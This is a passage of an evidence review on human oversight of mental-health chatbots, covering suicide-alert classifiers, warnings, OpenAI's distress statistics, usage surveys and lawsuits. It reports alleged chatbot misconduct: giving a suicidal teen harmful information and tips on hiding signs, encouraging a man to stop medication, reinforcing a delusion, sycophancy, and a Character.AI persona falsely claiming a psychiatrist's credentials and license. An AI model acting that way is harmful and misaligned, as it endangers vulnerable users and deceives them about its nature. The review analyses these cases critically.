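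In July, clinicians completed 71 suicide risk assessments with 53 people. They found no risk in 30 assessments, some risk but no current suicidal thoughts in 40, and immediate danger in one. Fifteen people made safety plans. In April, seven of the 22 people who completed the assessment showed some risk, and none was in immediate danger.

The one person in immediate danger had first set off an alert at the start of the study. Clinicians called, emailed and texted but got no answer. A month later, the person's questionnaire set off another alert. This time the person replied by text and described concrete plans for suicide. A clinician contacted a county crisis service, which arranged a visit with the local police. The person denied any suicidal intent, received information about local help and stayed at home.

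This case supports having clinicians who keep trying to reach the person, since a single automatic message might have achieved nothing. It also suggests that the time until clinicians make contact matters more than the time until their first attempt, because a service could report that it responded to the first alert within minutes even though a month passed before anyone spoke to the person.

It's unclear how well the conversation detector worked for Sona's users. On a separate set of test conversations rated by four experts, it caught all 58 with ongoing suicidal thoughts, a sensitivity of 100%, though with so few cases the true figure could be about 94%. It raised two false alarms among the 309 other conversations. The researchers don't report a positive predictive value for Sona's users or how many messages or conversations the detector read. If 20 of 10,000 conversations involved ongoing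 suicidal thoughts, the error rates from the test would give 20 correct alerts and about 65 false ones, a positive predictive value of 24%.

Clinicians looked for missed cases only in the conversations of people who had already set off an alert, and found none. The other 478 people in the July group never set off an alert, so anyone whose danger the detector missed completely would be among them. Glasner and colleagues accept that they can't calculate how many cases the detector missed. Reading a random sample of those 478 people's conversations, as clinicians did for Ash, would have given a better idea of that number.

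People may also have hidden their suicidal thoughts because they knew that a clinician might call, and some of those who didn't answer may have been avoiding the clinician. Most people whom clinicians reached already had some mental health treatment, and they might have preferred a call from their own therapist to one from a stranger.

The seven interviewees liked the attention, though it surprised several of them. One said, "I felt like people were concerned about me, and that made me feel good." Another was uneasy about giving emergency contacts to someone who had called "out of the blue". A clear notice at sign-up would help. Clinicians had reached all seven, so the interviews don't show how people who ignored the calls felt.

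The study also can't show whether the calls helped, because it had no comparison group. Of the 83 people in the July group who reported suicidal thoughts at the start and answered again a month later, 45 no longer reported any. Some would have improved anyway, and another 50 never answered again.

Staffing could limit how far the method spreads. Clinicians were on duty five days a week, and the researchers scheduled the questionnaire for those days. But users chose when to talk to Sona, and eight of the 50 conversation alerts came on weekends.

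A million users like the July group would produce about 77,000 conversation alerts a month. If each took a clinician 15 minutes, the service would need about 120 full-time clinicians just for those alerts. That is a lot for a free app, but having clinicians approve every message would take far more.

### Ten alerts and no phone calls

Clinicians can spend much of their time on alerts that turn out to be harmless. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot in which 125 adults used a Spring Health chatbot for two weeks. A classifier scanned conversations in real time and flagged 10 people, or 8%. Clinicians read all 10 conversations within two hours and decided that none required a phone call.

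Five alerts were about possible self-harm, two about harm to others and three about harm from someone else. The self-harm alerts came from people who mentioned death during a panic attack or the death of a loved one, or who felt like a burden. None had expressed suicidal thoughts. This isn't surprising, since the researchers had excluded anyone with recent suicidal thoughts and deliberately made the classifier very sensitive.

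None of the ten alerts involved a person who needed a call. If only such people count as true cases, the classifier's positive predictive value was zero, though with so few alerts the true value could be as high as 26%. The researchers don't report whether anyone read the conversations that raised no alert, so the classifier's sensitivity is unknown.

Some of the "false" alerts may have been useful. Feeling like a burden is one of the less obvious warning signs that Paulus and colleagues fear chatbots will overlook. It may not justify an urgent call, but a therapist would probably ask about it at the next session. A service that can only call someone immediately or do nothing will fail to use some of what its classifier finds.

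### Warnings about privacy and professional limits

Adding a warning to a chatbot costs almost nothing, and the warning reaches every user, including those a classifier would miss. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, randomly assigned 768 college students to read one of four descriptions of a university chatbot. One included a promise to protect personal information, one included a warning that the chatbot couldn't replace diagnosis, therapy or crisis care, one included both and one included neither. The students rated how they would use the chatbot on scales from 1 to 5.

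The risk of relying on the chatbot too much averaged 3.10 with neither the warning nor the privacy promise, 2.66 with the warning alone and 2.42 with both. Willingness to seek professional help rose from 3.34 with neither to 3.77 with the warning alone and 3.96 with both. The privacy promise alone barely changed either rating, but it made students more willing to use the chatbot for limited support (3.66, up from 3.28).

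The differences are sizable, but the students never used a chatbot. They read a warning that it couldn't replace a professional, then immediately answered questions about whether they would treat it as one. Someone who clicks past that warning may not remember it months later when in distress. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating it when a user mentions severe distress or self-harm, which would again depend on software detecting those mentions.

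A promise of privacy can conflict with alerts that let staff read a conversation. A service could reduce this conflict by explaining, before the first message, who might read the conversation and why.

The equivalent for college advice would be a warning to check every deadline on the college's website. A link to the right page next to the date would probably work better than a general statement that AI can make mistakes, because the student could check the date in seconds. The experiment didn't test either.

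### Trusted contacts and parents

A company that doesn't employ crisis clinicians can alert a friend or relative instead. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, an adult user names another adult, who has a week to accept. If automatic monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, the user sees a message that OpenAI may notify the contact, with suggestions for starting a conversation with that person. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation and decides whether to notify the contact. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* reports that the company aims to do this in under an hour and doesn't share transcripts.

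The human reviewer here protects against false alarms, which could frighten a friend and embarrass the user. The reviewer doesn't check ChatGPT's reply before the user reads it and can't help someone the monitoring missed.

Users also have to know that Trusted Contact exists. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of it. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT might suggest it to people who seemed suicidal while typing. By then it may be too late, since the contact has to accept first. OpenAI described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

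NPR estimates that more than a million people discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT each week. About 2,080 full-time reviewers would be needed to spend five minutes on one conversation from each person. A small team can read only a tiny fraction of these conversations, so software selects which ones a human sees. The one-hour target applies only to the conversations it selects.

ChatGPT also notifies parents if a linked teenager's account shows signs of severe distress, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk*. Meta announced a similar alert for parents of teenagers who repeatedly search for suicide-related terms on Instagram, though it covers searches, not chatbot conversations. A teenager may be upset about the parent who gets the alert, whereas an adult can choose a contact she trusts. A college applicant who is afraid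 of disappointing her parents may not tell a chatbot about her distress if she thinks they will find out.

OpenAI also says that it trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm instructions and suggest helplines, and that the app sometimes recommends a break after long use. The company told Business Standard that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that the company was still improving how its models recognize distress. These are a developer's descriptions of its own product, and they don't show how often the safeguards work. This matters most in long conversations, where tests have found that some models become less safe.

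## Observational studies, usage records and surveys

According to Harvard GSAS's *The Therapist in Your Pocket*, one research team has suggested that ChatGPT may now be the largest provider of mental health support in the United States. Company records and surveys give a rough idea of how many people use chatbots this way, but it's much harder to learn from them whether the chatbots helped.

### OpenAI's counts of people in distress

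The most detailed company figures are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI wrote guides to the signs of distress in a conversation, had outside experts review its definitions, and estimated how common these signs were in ordinary use of ChatGPT:

| Possible sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
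| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports that OpenAI had announced 800 million weekly users earlier the same month. The number of people who showed signs of suicidal planning or intent was therefore:

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

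The Decoder uses the same method to estimate that 560,000 people show signs of psychosis or mania. Adding the categories together would count some people more than once, because one person can fall into several.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but does not update the earlier shares of users. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplied the old share by this larger user count and got over 1.35 million people a week. That figure is correct only if the share stayed the same, and OpenAI had warned that its estimates might change materially.

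The 0.15% covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The patient who writes on Sunday night that she doesn't see the point of carrying on might not be in it. (OpenAI's 0.05% of messages also includes implicit signs, so the two shares measure slightly different things.)

The count also depends on the software that finds these conversations. If we know its positive predictive value and sensitivity, we can correct for its mistakes:

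True cases = flagged cases × positive predictive value ÷ sensitivity

OpenAI accepts some false alarms in order to find more real cases, but it doesn't report what share of the 1.2 million flagged people were truly at risk or what share of all at-risk people the software caught. If those shares were 50% and 80%, the true number of people at risk would be 750,000. If they were 90% and 45%, it would be 2.4 million.

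A weekly figure also can't be turned into a yearly one. The yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million people, if the same people wrote about suicide every week, to 62 million, if they were different people every week.

OpenAI's newest model followed the company's rules in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI had deliberately chosen difficult conversations and warned that the error rates don't apply to ordinary use. ABC7 News misreads this result when it also reports that OpenAI admits ChatGPT fails to direct people to helplines 9% of the time. For ordinary use, OpenAI reported only that faulty replies about suicide and self-harm had fallen by an estimated 65%. The rate could have fallen from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. If each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant reply a week, 84,000 replies a week would be faulty at 7%, and 8,400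 at 0.7%.

None of these figures show whether ChatGPT made anyone suicidal or how many people felt better afterwards.

### OpenAI's figures on teenagers

In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenagers. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, less than 2% of teens talk to ChatGPT for more than three hours straight. An average of under 15 minutes a day is compatible with some very heavy use, because if 2% of teens spent three hours a day on ChatGPT, they would add only 3.6 minutes to the average.

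InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026), a Greek news report, adds that more than 80% of the teens with these long sessions had made at least one request related to learning. This figure would include a teenager who asked one algebra question and spent the rest of the time talking about her loneliness.

OpenAI also reported that users paused or left within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared. Some of those users would have stopped anyway. To find out how many, OpenAI could randomly withhold the reminder from some users and compare how often each group stops.

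On the same day, the nonprofit Common Sense Media reported that in its tests, alerts to parents about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders often came late or not at all. OpenAI said Common Sense Media might have run the tests before the alerts were fully active.

### Surveys of people who use chatbots for support

Surveys can include users of every chatbot, and they don't depend on software to recognize distress. The best recent source on American teenagers is the Pew Research Center. In autumn 2025 it surveyed 1,458 teens aged 13 to 17 online and weighted the results to represent those living with their parents, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, describes Pew's findings on what teens use chatbots for. Gizmodo, NPR and Harvard GSAS mention several other surveys:

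| People surveyed | Use | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| US teens (Pew) | Emotional support or advice | 12% | Silberling |
| US teens (Pew) | Casual conversation | 16% | Silberling |
| Teens (Common Sense Media) | Social interaction and relationships | About 1 in 3 | Gizmodo |
| Teens and young adults (*JAMA Pediatrics*) | Mental health support | Up to 1 in 5 | NPR |
| College-age adults | Mental health or emotional support | About 22% | Harvard GSAS |
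| Adults (Bipartisan Policy Center) | Digital tools for mental health, including chatbots | 3 in 10 | NPR |

Much of the variation probably comes from differences in wording. A teenager who asks ChatGPT how to answer a friend's angry text might count under "social interaction and relationships" but not under "emotional support". The adult figure is the least useful here because it includes other digital tools, so it could count someone who uses a meditation app.

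Even the lowest figure, 12%, would mean that 120 students in a high school of 1,000 use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and the school's counselors may not know which students they are.

A Harvard GSAS article reports even higher figures for people with mental health conditions. Among those who have ever used a language model, 49% turn to AI for support, 66% of them at least monthly. The article doesn't name the surveys behind these numbers, so they are much weaker evidence than Pew's.

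According to the same article, this is partly because AI is anonymous and available at three in the morning, when campus counseling centers are closed. About one in three students would rather discuss a serious matter with AI than with another person. In one survey, about 40% said they used AI to practice skills such as handling a conflict or being more assertive. Rehearsing a hard conversation with a chatbot before having it with a roommate is quite different from talking to the chatbot to avoid the roommate.

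Black youth are three times more likely to use AI for emotional support daily, and young people in financial hardship are four times more likely to rely on it emotionally, according to research cited by Peter Forkner, a psychologist whose talk the article describes. AI may be filling a gap where therapy is hardest to get, as the article suggests, but the article gives only ratios. A threefold difference could mean 6% compared with 2%, or 60% compared with 20%.

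About a third of students find conversations with AI at least as satisfying as talking to a friend, but that doesn't mean the conversations help them. A student who says her friends all hate her may rate a sycophantic chatbot that agrees more highly than one that asks how she knows. Forkner similarly says that these systems are built to please rather than to be accurate.

Surveys are even worse for counting harm, because they exclude people who have died, and people in the middle of a psychotic episode are unlikely to fill them in.

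### How many students ask chatbots about college

In a November 2025 survey, EAB found that 46% of high school students use AI tools in their college search, according to *To Reach Students, College Marketers Prioritize AI Visibility*. AcademicJobs' *AI Chatbots in College Admissions* gives an EAB figure of 26% from earlier in 2025. It also cites Ruffalo Noel Levitz, an enrollment consulting firm, which found that a third of students had used AI for planning in 2024. Use has probably grown, but these surveys can't show how fast, because a student who asked ChatGPT which majors lead to nursing might say yes to "planning" and no to "college search".

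EAB is also a consulting firm, and its sample of more than 5,000 teens isn't necessarily representative. If such a survey reaches students through lists of people already interested in college, it will miss many of those who get the least help. We also can't tell from a yes how much was at stake, since a student who asks which colleges have good swimming pools counts the same as one who asks when her financial aid form is due.

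Some students act on what chatbots tell them. *To Reach Students, College Marketers Prioritize AI Visibility* quotes a mother whose daughter applied early decision to Northwestern University partly because ChatGPT encouraged her. Early decision usually commits a student to attend if admitted, so she gives up the chance to compare financial aid offers. The daughter was admitted, but a family whose daughter was rejected or offered too little aid might describe the experience less favorably.

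OpenAI's usage research is of little help in measuring how often students ask ChatGPT for college advice. *What ChatGPT Users Want* describes a study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist in which users sought guidance in 28.3% of conversations, but that category is far broader than college advice. The study also excluded users under 18, and therefore most high school students.

OpenAI plans to give college advice more systematically through its College Planner, which InfoCom reports will collect application requirements, deadlines and financial aid steps for the colleges each student chooses. The first version is for American students in grades 10 to 12 who want to attend four-year colleges. OpenAI would know which colleges each student had chosen, which could make it easier to correct a wrong deadline.

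### Safespace, a chatbot for students in counseling

Usage records are more informative when researchers also know something about the users. *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* (Pinna, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which counselors at a Swiss university offered a chatbot to 100 students who had come to them about personal problems or their careers. The study began in March 2024, and students had access to the app for two or four weeks. Of the 100 students, 47 accepted, 42 completed the first survey, 20 used the chatbot enough for the researchers to include them in the analysis, and six completed the final survey.

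Counselors didn't offer the app to students they considered at high risk. The researchers also excluded anyone with severe depression or any thoughts of self-harm on the PHQ-9.

Safespace answered students directly. If the software detected suicidal thoughts or self-harm, it stopped the model's replies and showed an emergency message that university counselors had helped write. Nobody read the conversations, even afterwards, because Pinna and colleagues gave up access to them to protect the students' privacy. This privacy may have made students more willing to use the app, and 39 of the 42 trusted its safeguards at the start. But it also means the study can't show whether any reply was wrong or harmful.

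Pinna and colleagues report an average of 17.5 exchanges with the chatbot between 10 p.m. and 9 a.m., compared with 4.6 during the rest of the day. They suggest that students use it when counselors and friends are unavailable. This is plausible, but the figures are weak evidence for it. The 20 students had 286 exchanges in total, or 14.3 each, so the night average of 17.5 must exclude students who never used the chatbot at night. Two or three students who used it heavily at night could account for much of the difference.

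Students with more symptoms of depression also seemed to confide in the chatbot more, opening up emotionally in 99% of their sessions, compared with 84% for the others. But Pinna and colleagues included only students who opened up at least once, which raises both figures. The paper also gives conflicting counts of the students with more symptoms, eight in one place and twelve in another.

Four students called the chatbot a useful addition to counseling. One saw it as "a good in-between option" rather than a replacement for coaching. Others complained about technical problems or forgot that they had it. Of the 22 students who gave feedback, 19 gave it to the university's counselors in person, and few students would tell a counselor that they preferred the chatbot.

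At least one researcher was affiliated with the company behind Safespace. The researchers describe their results as exploratory and call for a larger randomized trial.

### A chatbot alongside group therapy in England

*Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025) studied Limbic Care, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, in ordinary treatment. The study followed 244 patients in 11 therapy groups at five services of NHS Talking Therapies, a program in England's public health service. All the patients could attend group CBT sessions led by a clinician, who also assigned exercises to do at home. 150 patients chose to do the exercises with the chatbot, and 94 used ordinary worksheets.

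The patients who chose the chatbot did much better:

| Outcome | Difference from the worksheet group |
|---|---|
| Therapy sessions missed | 15 percentage points lower |
| Patients who dropped out of therapy | 23 points lower |
| Patients whose symptoms clearly improved | 21 points higher |
| Patients who recovered | 25 points higher |

"Recovered" means that a patient's symptoms were severe enough to count as a clinical case at the start of treatment but not at the end.

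These are large differences, but the patients had chosen their own group. The two groups were similar in age and severity of symptoms, and Habicht and colleagues adjusted for differences in gender and sexual orientation, but not for motivation. Someone who installs an extra app in the first week of therapy is probably also more likely to attend later sessions. A patient who had already decided to quit had little reason to install it, and would then count as a dropout from the worksheet group.

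Patients who completed more exercises in the app also attended more sessions. The exercises may have kept them in therapy, but the same pattern would appear even if the app had no effect, because patients who leave therapy stop getting exercises from their therapists.

App use also fell quickly, from 79% of the chatbot group doing exercises in the first week to 19% in the sixth, although treatment typically lasted eight to ten weeks. Such brief use would be a surprising cause of so large a reduction in dropouts, though early help might have been enough to keep some people in treatment.

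The randomized trial by McFadyen and colleagues gives another reason for doubt. Symptoms improved about equally in people who used Limbic Care and people who used a digital workbook. The people in that trial weren't attending group therapy as part of the study, so the chatbot may work better when patients also see a therapist. Or the patients in England who chose it may have been more likely to do well anyway. Randomly assigning patients within therapy groups would separate these explanations, and Habicht and colleagues, most of whom worked for Limbic, recommend a randomized trial.

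They also estimate that the higher recovery rate would be worth £228 per patient, assuming the chatbot caused all of it. The chatbot would have added none of that value if the difference came entirely from who chose to use it.

Nobody approved the chatbot's replies before patients read them, but a clinician chose the exercises and led the group sessions, and Limbic's research team monitored the conversations. A therapist who meets regularly with a patient can also notice when the patient has become more withdrawn.

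### Whether chatbots replace human care or lead people to it

The English study is the most encouraging evidence here that a chatbot can help keep people in human care, but it doesn't establish cause and covers only people who had already found a therapist. The evidence on people who hadn't is little more than individual remarks. In a separate survey of 113 people with symptoms of anxiety or depression, Habicht and colleagues asked Limbic Care users about its benefits. One felt "more empowered to talk to my doctor and partner" about low mood, but nobody checked whether they did.

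OpenAI trains ChatGPT to guide people in distress toward professionals, friends and family, but its published results measure only whether the replies follow the company's rules, not whether those people get help.

The evidence that chatbots replace human care is no better. Many students say they would rather discuss serious matters with AI, but this doesn't show that they see human counselors less. Suppose 22 of every 100 students at each of two universities use AI for support. At one university, all 22 would otherwise have told nobody, while at the other, 11 of them would have gone to the counseling center. A survey of chatbot use would give 22% at both, although the chatbot replaced counselors only at the second.

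Appointment records can also miss patients who still see a therapist but confide in a chatbot instead. NPR describes a 29-year-old woman who had a therapist but told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts. One case can't show how common this is, but it is a reason for researchers to ask patients what they tell a chatbot and leave out in therapy, as well as whether they still attend.

A university could get better evidence from its own records. Harvard GSAS reports that TimelyCare, the telehealth partner of Harvard's counseling service, is introducing a chatbot that refers students back to the counseling service when they need support in person. With students' consent, the counseling service could count how many referred students make an appointment and how many attend. If it offered the chatbot to a random half of students first, it could also compare how much each half used counseling.

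The same method would work for college advice. EAB's figure doesn't show whether students ask ChatGPT instead of a counselor or before seeing one. A high school could give a randomly chosen half of its seniors a college chatbot in September, then compare how often each half met with a counselor and how many filed for financial aid on time.

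## Case reports and lawsuits

Unlike surveys and company counts, news investigations and court papers can describe individual cases in detail, often using the whole chat log. But a lawsuit starts with a complaint, in which one side sets out what it hopes to prove. A judge who lets the case continue hasn't decided that the complaint is true, and a settlement ends the case before a court decides whether it is. No ruling described below decides whether a chatbot harmed someone.

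### How Tessa came to give weight-loss advice

Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot that encouraged weight loss, began as a cautious project. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) paid to develop it. According to KFF Health News, only about 20% of people with eating disorders get formal help, and the researchers meant Tessa for those who never receive treatment. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, said in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) that the team wrote every reply in advance because AI wasn't ready for these patients. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, cited a randomized trial of Tessa with 700 women, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot*.

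The company Cass operated Tessa for free. In 2022 Cass upgraded its systems and added a feature that used generative AI to answer questions. Its founder, Michiel Rauws, says NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson says that nobody told NEDA and that it would have refused. NEDA told Cheddar News that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Whoever is right, the trial had tested a different product from the one people were using under the same name in 2023.

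In March 2023 NEDA told its helpline volunteers it would close the helpline, which had run for more than 20 years, and use Tessa more. Fortune (2023) reported that officials cited growing waits and the legal risks of a largely volunteer staff. The helpline's workers had voted to unionize, and former workers called the closure anti-union. Thompson later said the decisions about the helpline and Tessa were separate.

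Several people noticed that something was wrong with Tessa:

| Date | What someone noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Monika Ostroff, head of another eating disorders association, saw Tessa divide snacks into healthy and "unhealthy" ones | NEDA passed on her screenshots, and the wording quickly disappeared |
| Early 2023 | NEDA reported a generated answer that broke its guidelines, according to Rauws | Cass says it fixed the problem; Thompson says she doesn't know which incident he means |
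| Spring 2023 | Faith Fischetti, a helpline volunteer, asked common questions and got unrelated links | Tessa stayed online |
| Late May 2023 | Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder herself, got tips on losing weight and cutting calories | NEDA took Tessa down on May 30 |

According to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023), NEDA at first dismissed Maxwell's claim and later deleted that denial, but it suspended the chatbot less than 24 hours after she sent it her screenshots. The suspension came seven months after Ostroff's complaint, when the generative feature had been running for at least five months.

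Ostroff, Fischetti and Maxwell all knew the field and were checking Tessa's answers. Daily Dot describes other testers who received similar diet advice, including one who works for a company that treats eating disorders. A user who was ill and wanted to lose weight might have been grateful for the same advice. The screenshots show what Tessa wrote to testers, but nobody knows how many patients read similar advice or acted on it.

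A human who approved each reply might not have caught the bad advice unless she knew about eating disorders, since Maxwell said it "might sound benign to the general listener". Having a specialist test the new feature before Cass switched it on would have taken much less work than reviewing every reply. An obvious first test for a chatbot on an eating disorder website is to ask it how to lose weight. Ostroff's complaint gave NEDA another chance to find the problem. Removing one bad sentence didn't address the cause, but reading a sample of Tessa's conversations could have revealed that it was composing answers nobody had written.

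Rauws and Fitzsimmons-Craft also disagree about the snack advice. He says it came from Tessa's fixed script, and she says her team never wrote it. If he is right, a scripted chatbot can also fail when the wrong person writes or approves the script.

### "Emilie" and the Pennsylvania medical board

In May 2026 Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion app Character.AI, over a character named Emilie. According to National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026), the board alleges that a state investigator searched the app for "psychiatry" and found Emilie, whom the app presented as a doctor of psychiatry. Her claimed credentials included medical school at Imperial College London, seven years of practice, and licenses in the United Kingdom and Pennsylvania.

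The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. He asked if she could do the assessment herself, to see whether medication might help. She replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." The character also gave him an invalid Pennsylvania license number.

The board wants the court to order the company to stop practicing medicine unlawfully. The National Law Review described the suit less than two weeks after it was filed, in an article that includes no response from the company. Kentucky had already sued Character Technologies in January 2026, alleging that its chatbots encourage suicide, self-injury and isolation among children.

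Nobody was ill in the Emilie conversation, so it resembles a test with a scripted patient more than a case of harm. It may be stronger evidence than most of the cases below that the failure is possible, because anyone can check the character's claims, for example by looking up a license number. The conversation doesn't show how many real patients believed Emilie, or whether any of them put off seeing a doctor.

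Reviewing every message before it is sent would be a laborious way to catch a character's false credentials. A person who read the character's profile before the app published it could have seen them once, instead of looking for them in thousands of conversations. Software could also search existing profiles for medical titles. These checks would miss a character that claimed a license only during a chat, and they would also flag harmless characters, such as a surgeon in a hospital drama. A human would still have to decide which characters people might consult about a real illness.

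### The Raine family's suit against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a California high school student, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in 2025, at 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that he told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts in December 2024 and that it gave him information that could help him act on them. They say it sometimes offered crisis resources but often didn't, and that after an earlier attempt it advised him on hiding the signs.

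According to Tech Policy Press, the family alleges that OpenAI's own monitoring software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90% confidence.

If these figures are correct, the software detected the danger many times. At 30 seconds a message, a reviewer could have read the 23 most alarming ones in about 12 minutes and all 377 in just over three hours. The same reviewer would also have had alerts from a huge number of other users, so these messages are easier to single out in hindsight. But repeated alerts from one account are much stronger evidence than a single alert. A joke or a line from a novel might cause one or two alerts, but is less likely to explain dozens over several months. A service with few reviewers could therefore rank users by their whole history and review the highest-ranked first.

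The family also argues that OpenAI could have stopped these conversations without a human reviewer. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they claim the company already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it to block conversations about self-harm.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, in a November 2025 court filing, the company said ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* adds that the company blamed his "misuse" of the product and said he had broken its terms of service, which forbid asking for advice about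 suicide. OpenAI also said that the complaint quoted the chat logs selectively, which outsiders can't check because the logs are under seal. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Raine for using ChatGPT as the company had programmed it to act.

Both sides' counts could be accurate, since over several months ChatGPT could have urged Raine to seek help 100 times and given the replies his parents describe at other times. Even if OpenAI's number is right, it isn't a good argument for relying on automatic advice. After the tenth suggestion to call someone had failed, a person might have tried something else, as Sona's clinicians did when they kept contacting a user who hadn't answered. However, OpenAI says Raine told ChatGPT that he had reached out to people he trusted and they ignored him, so involving a human would not have guaranteed help.

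When the family sued, OpenAI said it was planning parental controls and might build a network of licensed professionals who could respond through ChatGPT, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (2025). The later Trusted Contact feature alerts a friend or relative, who may have no training, rather than escalating to a clinician as such a network would.

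The case is still in its early stages. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 suits against OpenAI, including this one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August, the judge now in charge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

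### The Character.AI settlements and the state suits

The first well-known suit of this kind concerned a 14-year-old boy who grew attached to a character on Character.AI over several months. KQED reports the allegation that when he told the chatbot about his distress, it reinforced his suicidal thoughts instead of directing him to help. He later took his own life. Character.AI did not respond to KQED's questions. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this suit and several others from families. The settlements are neither an admission nor a finding that the chatbot caused his death, since companies may settle for other reasons, such as avoiding the cost and publicity of a trial.

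A reviewer would have had a harder job here than in the Raine case, because people on Character.AI often write as part of a story. "I'm coming home to you" could be a line of dialogue or a boy's farewell. A reviewer who read only that message could easily approve a romantic reply. She would need the earlier conversations, and perhaps the boy's age, to understand what he meant.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain that the eight mainly accuse the company of telling people, especially parents, that its products were safe without good reason to say so. The harms the states cite include the products encouraging suicide and delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. The states also describe ChatGPT's sycophancy as a way of making people dependent. Florida raises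 similar concerns, so courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims.

Florida's attorney general announced a subpoena to OpenAI over a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT before a shooting at Florida State University, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*. In response to a separate lawsuit about a stalker, OpenAI said it had kept improving ChatGPT's ability to recognize distress and guide people toward real-world support.

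Eight of the nine state suits date from October and share lawyers and long identical passages, so as evidence they are closer to one argument made in eight courts than to eight separate investigations that reached the same conclusion. A state might also win by showing that OpenAI misled parents about safety, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular injury.

### Advice on medication and the reinforcement of delusions

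David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington State, began using ChatGPT in June 2025 to help him write poetry. He alleges in a lawsuit, described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026), that he came to depend on it for medical advice and emotional support. When he decided not to take a newly prescribed mood stabilizer, ChatGPT allegedly said he had "every right" to stop and offered to help him come off it. It also allegedly told him he could safely combine two other drugs. He spent several weeks in hospital that year, first voluntarily and then involuntarily.

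Rosenthal acknowledges in his suit that ChatGPT sometimes urged him to follow his doctor's orders. He had experienced depression and bipolar behavior before. OpenAI did not respond to CBS News, and the suit is so recent that no court has weighed its claims.

A pharmacist who had Rosenthal's medical record and reviewed ChatGPT's replies before he saw them could have caught bad advice about drugs, but a reviewer with only the message might not have known what his doctor had prescribed. The doctor apparently wasn't part of these conversations. Telling the doctor that Rosenthal planned to stop his medication might have helped more than a better reply from ChatGPT, but a general-purpose chatbot has no connection to a user's doctor, and Rosenthal might not have agreed to one.

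In another suit, filed in July 2026, Michael Lines alleges that ChatGPT strengthened his belief that he was Jesus. International Business Times Australia's *Man Sues OpenAI After Claiming ChatGPT Fueled Belief He Was Jesus* (2026) reports that Lines had told the chatbot about his bipolar disorder. After a manic episode got him removed from a plane, ChatGPT allegedly called the incident a "special summons and supernatural experience". When he later wrote that he worried he was in "a crazy delusion", it allegedly encouraged him to put his doubts aside. Lines later attempted suicide, and a wellness check saved his life.

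If the log is accurate, its most important part is the moment when the man questioned his own delusion. A therapist could have used that moment to help him, but according to Lines the chatbot ended that opportunity. A reviewer would have needed no special skill to see the problem in that exchange, but she would have had to read it the day he wrote it, because his delusion continued to grow.

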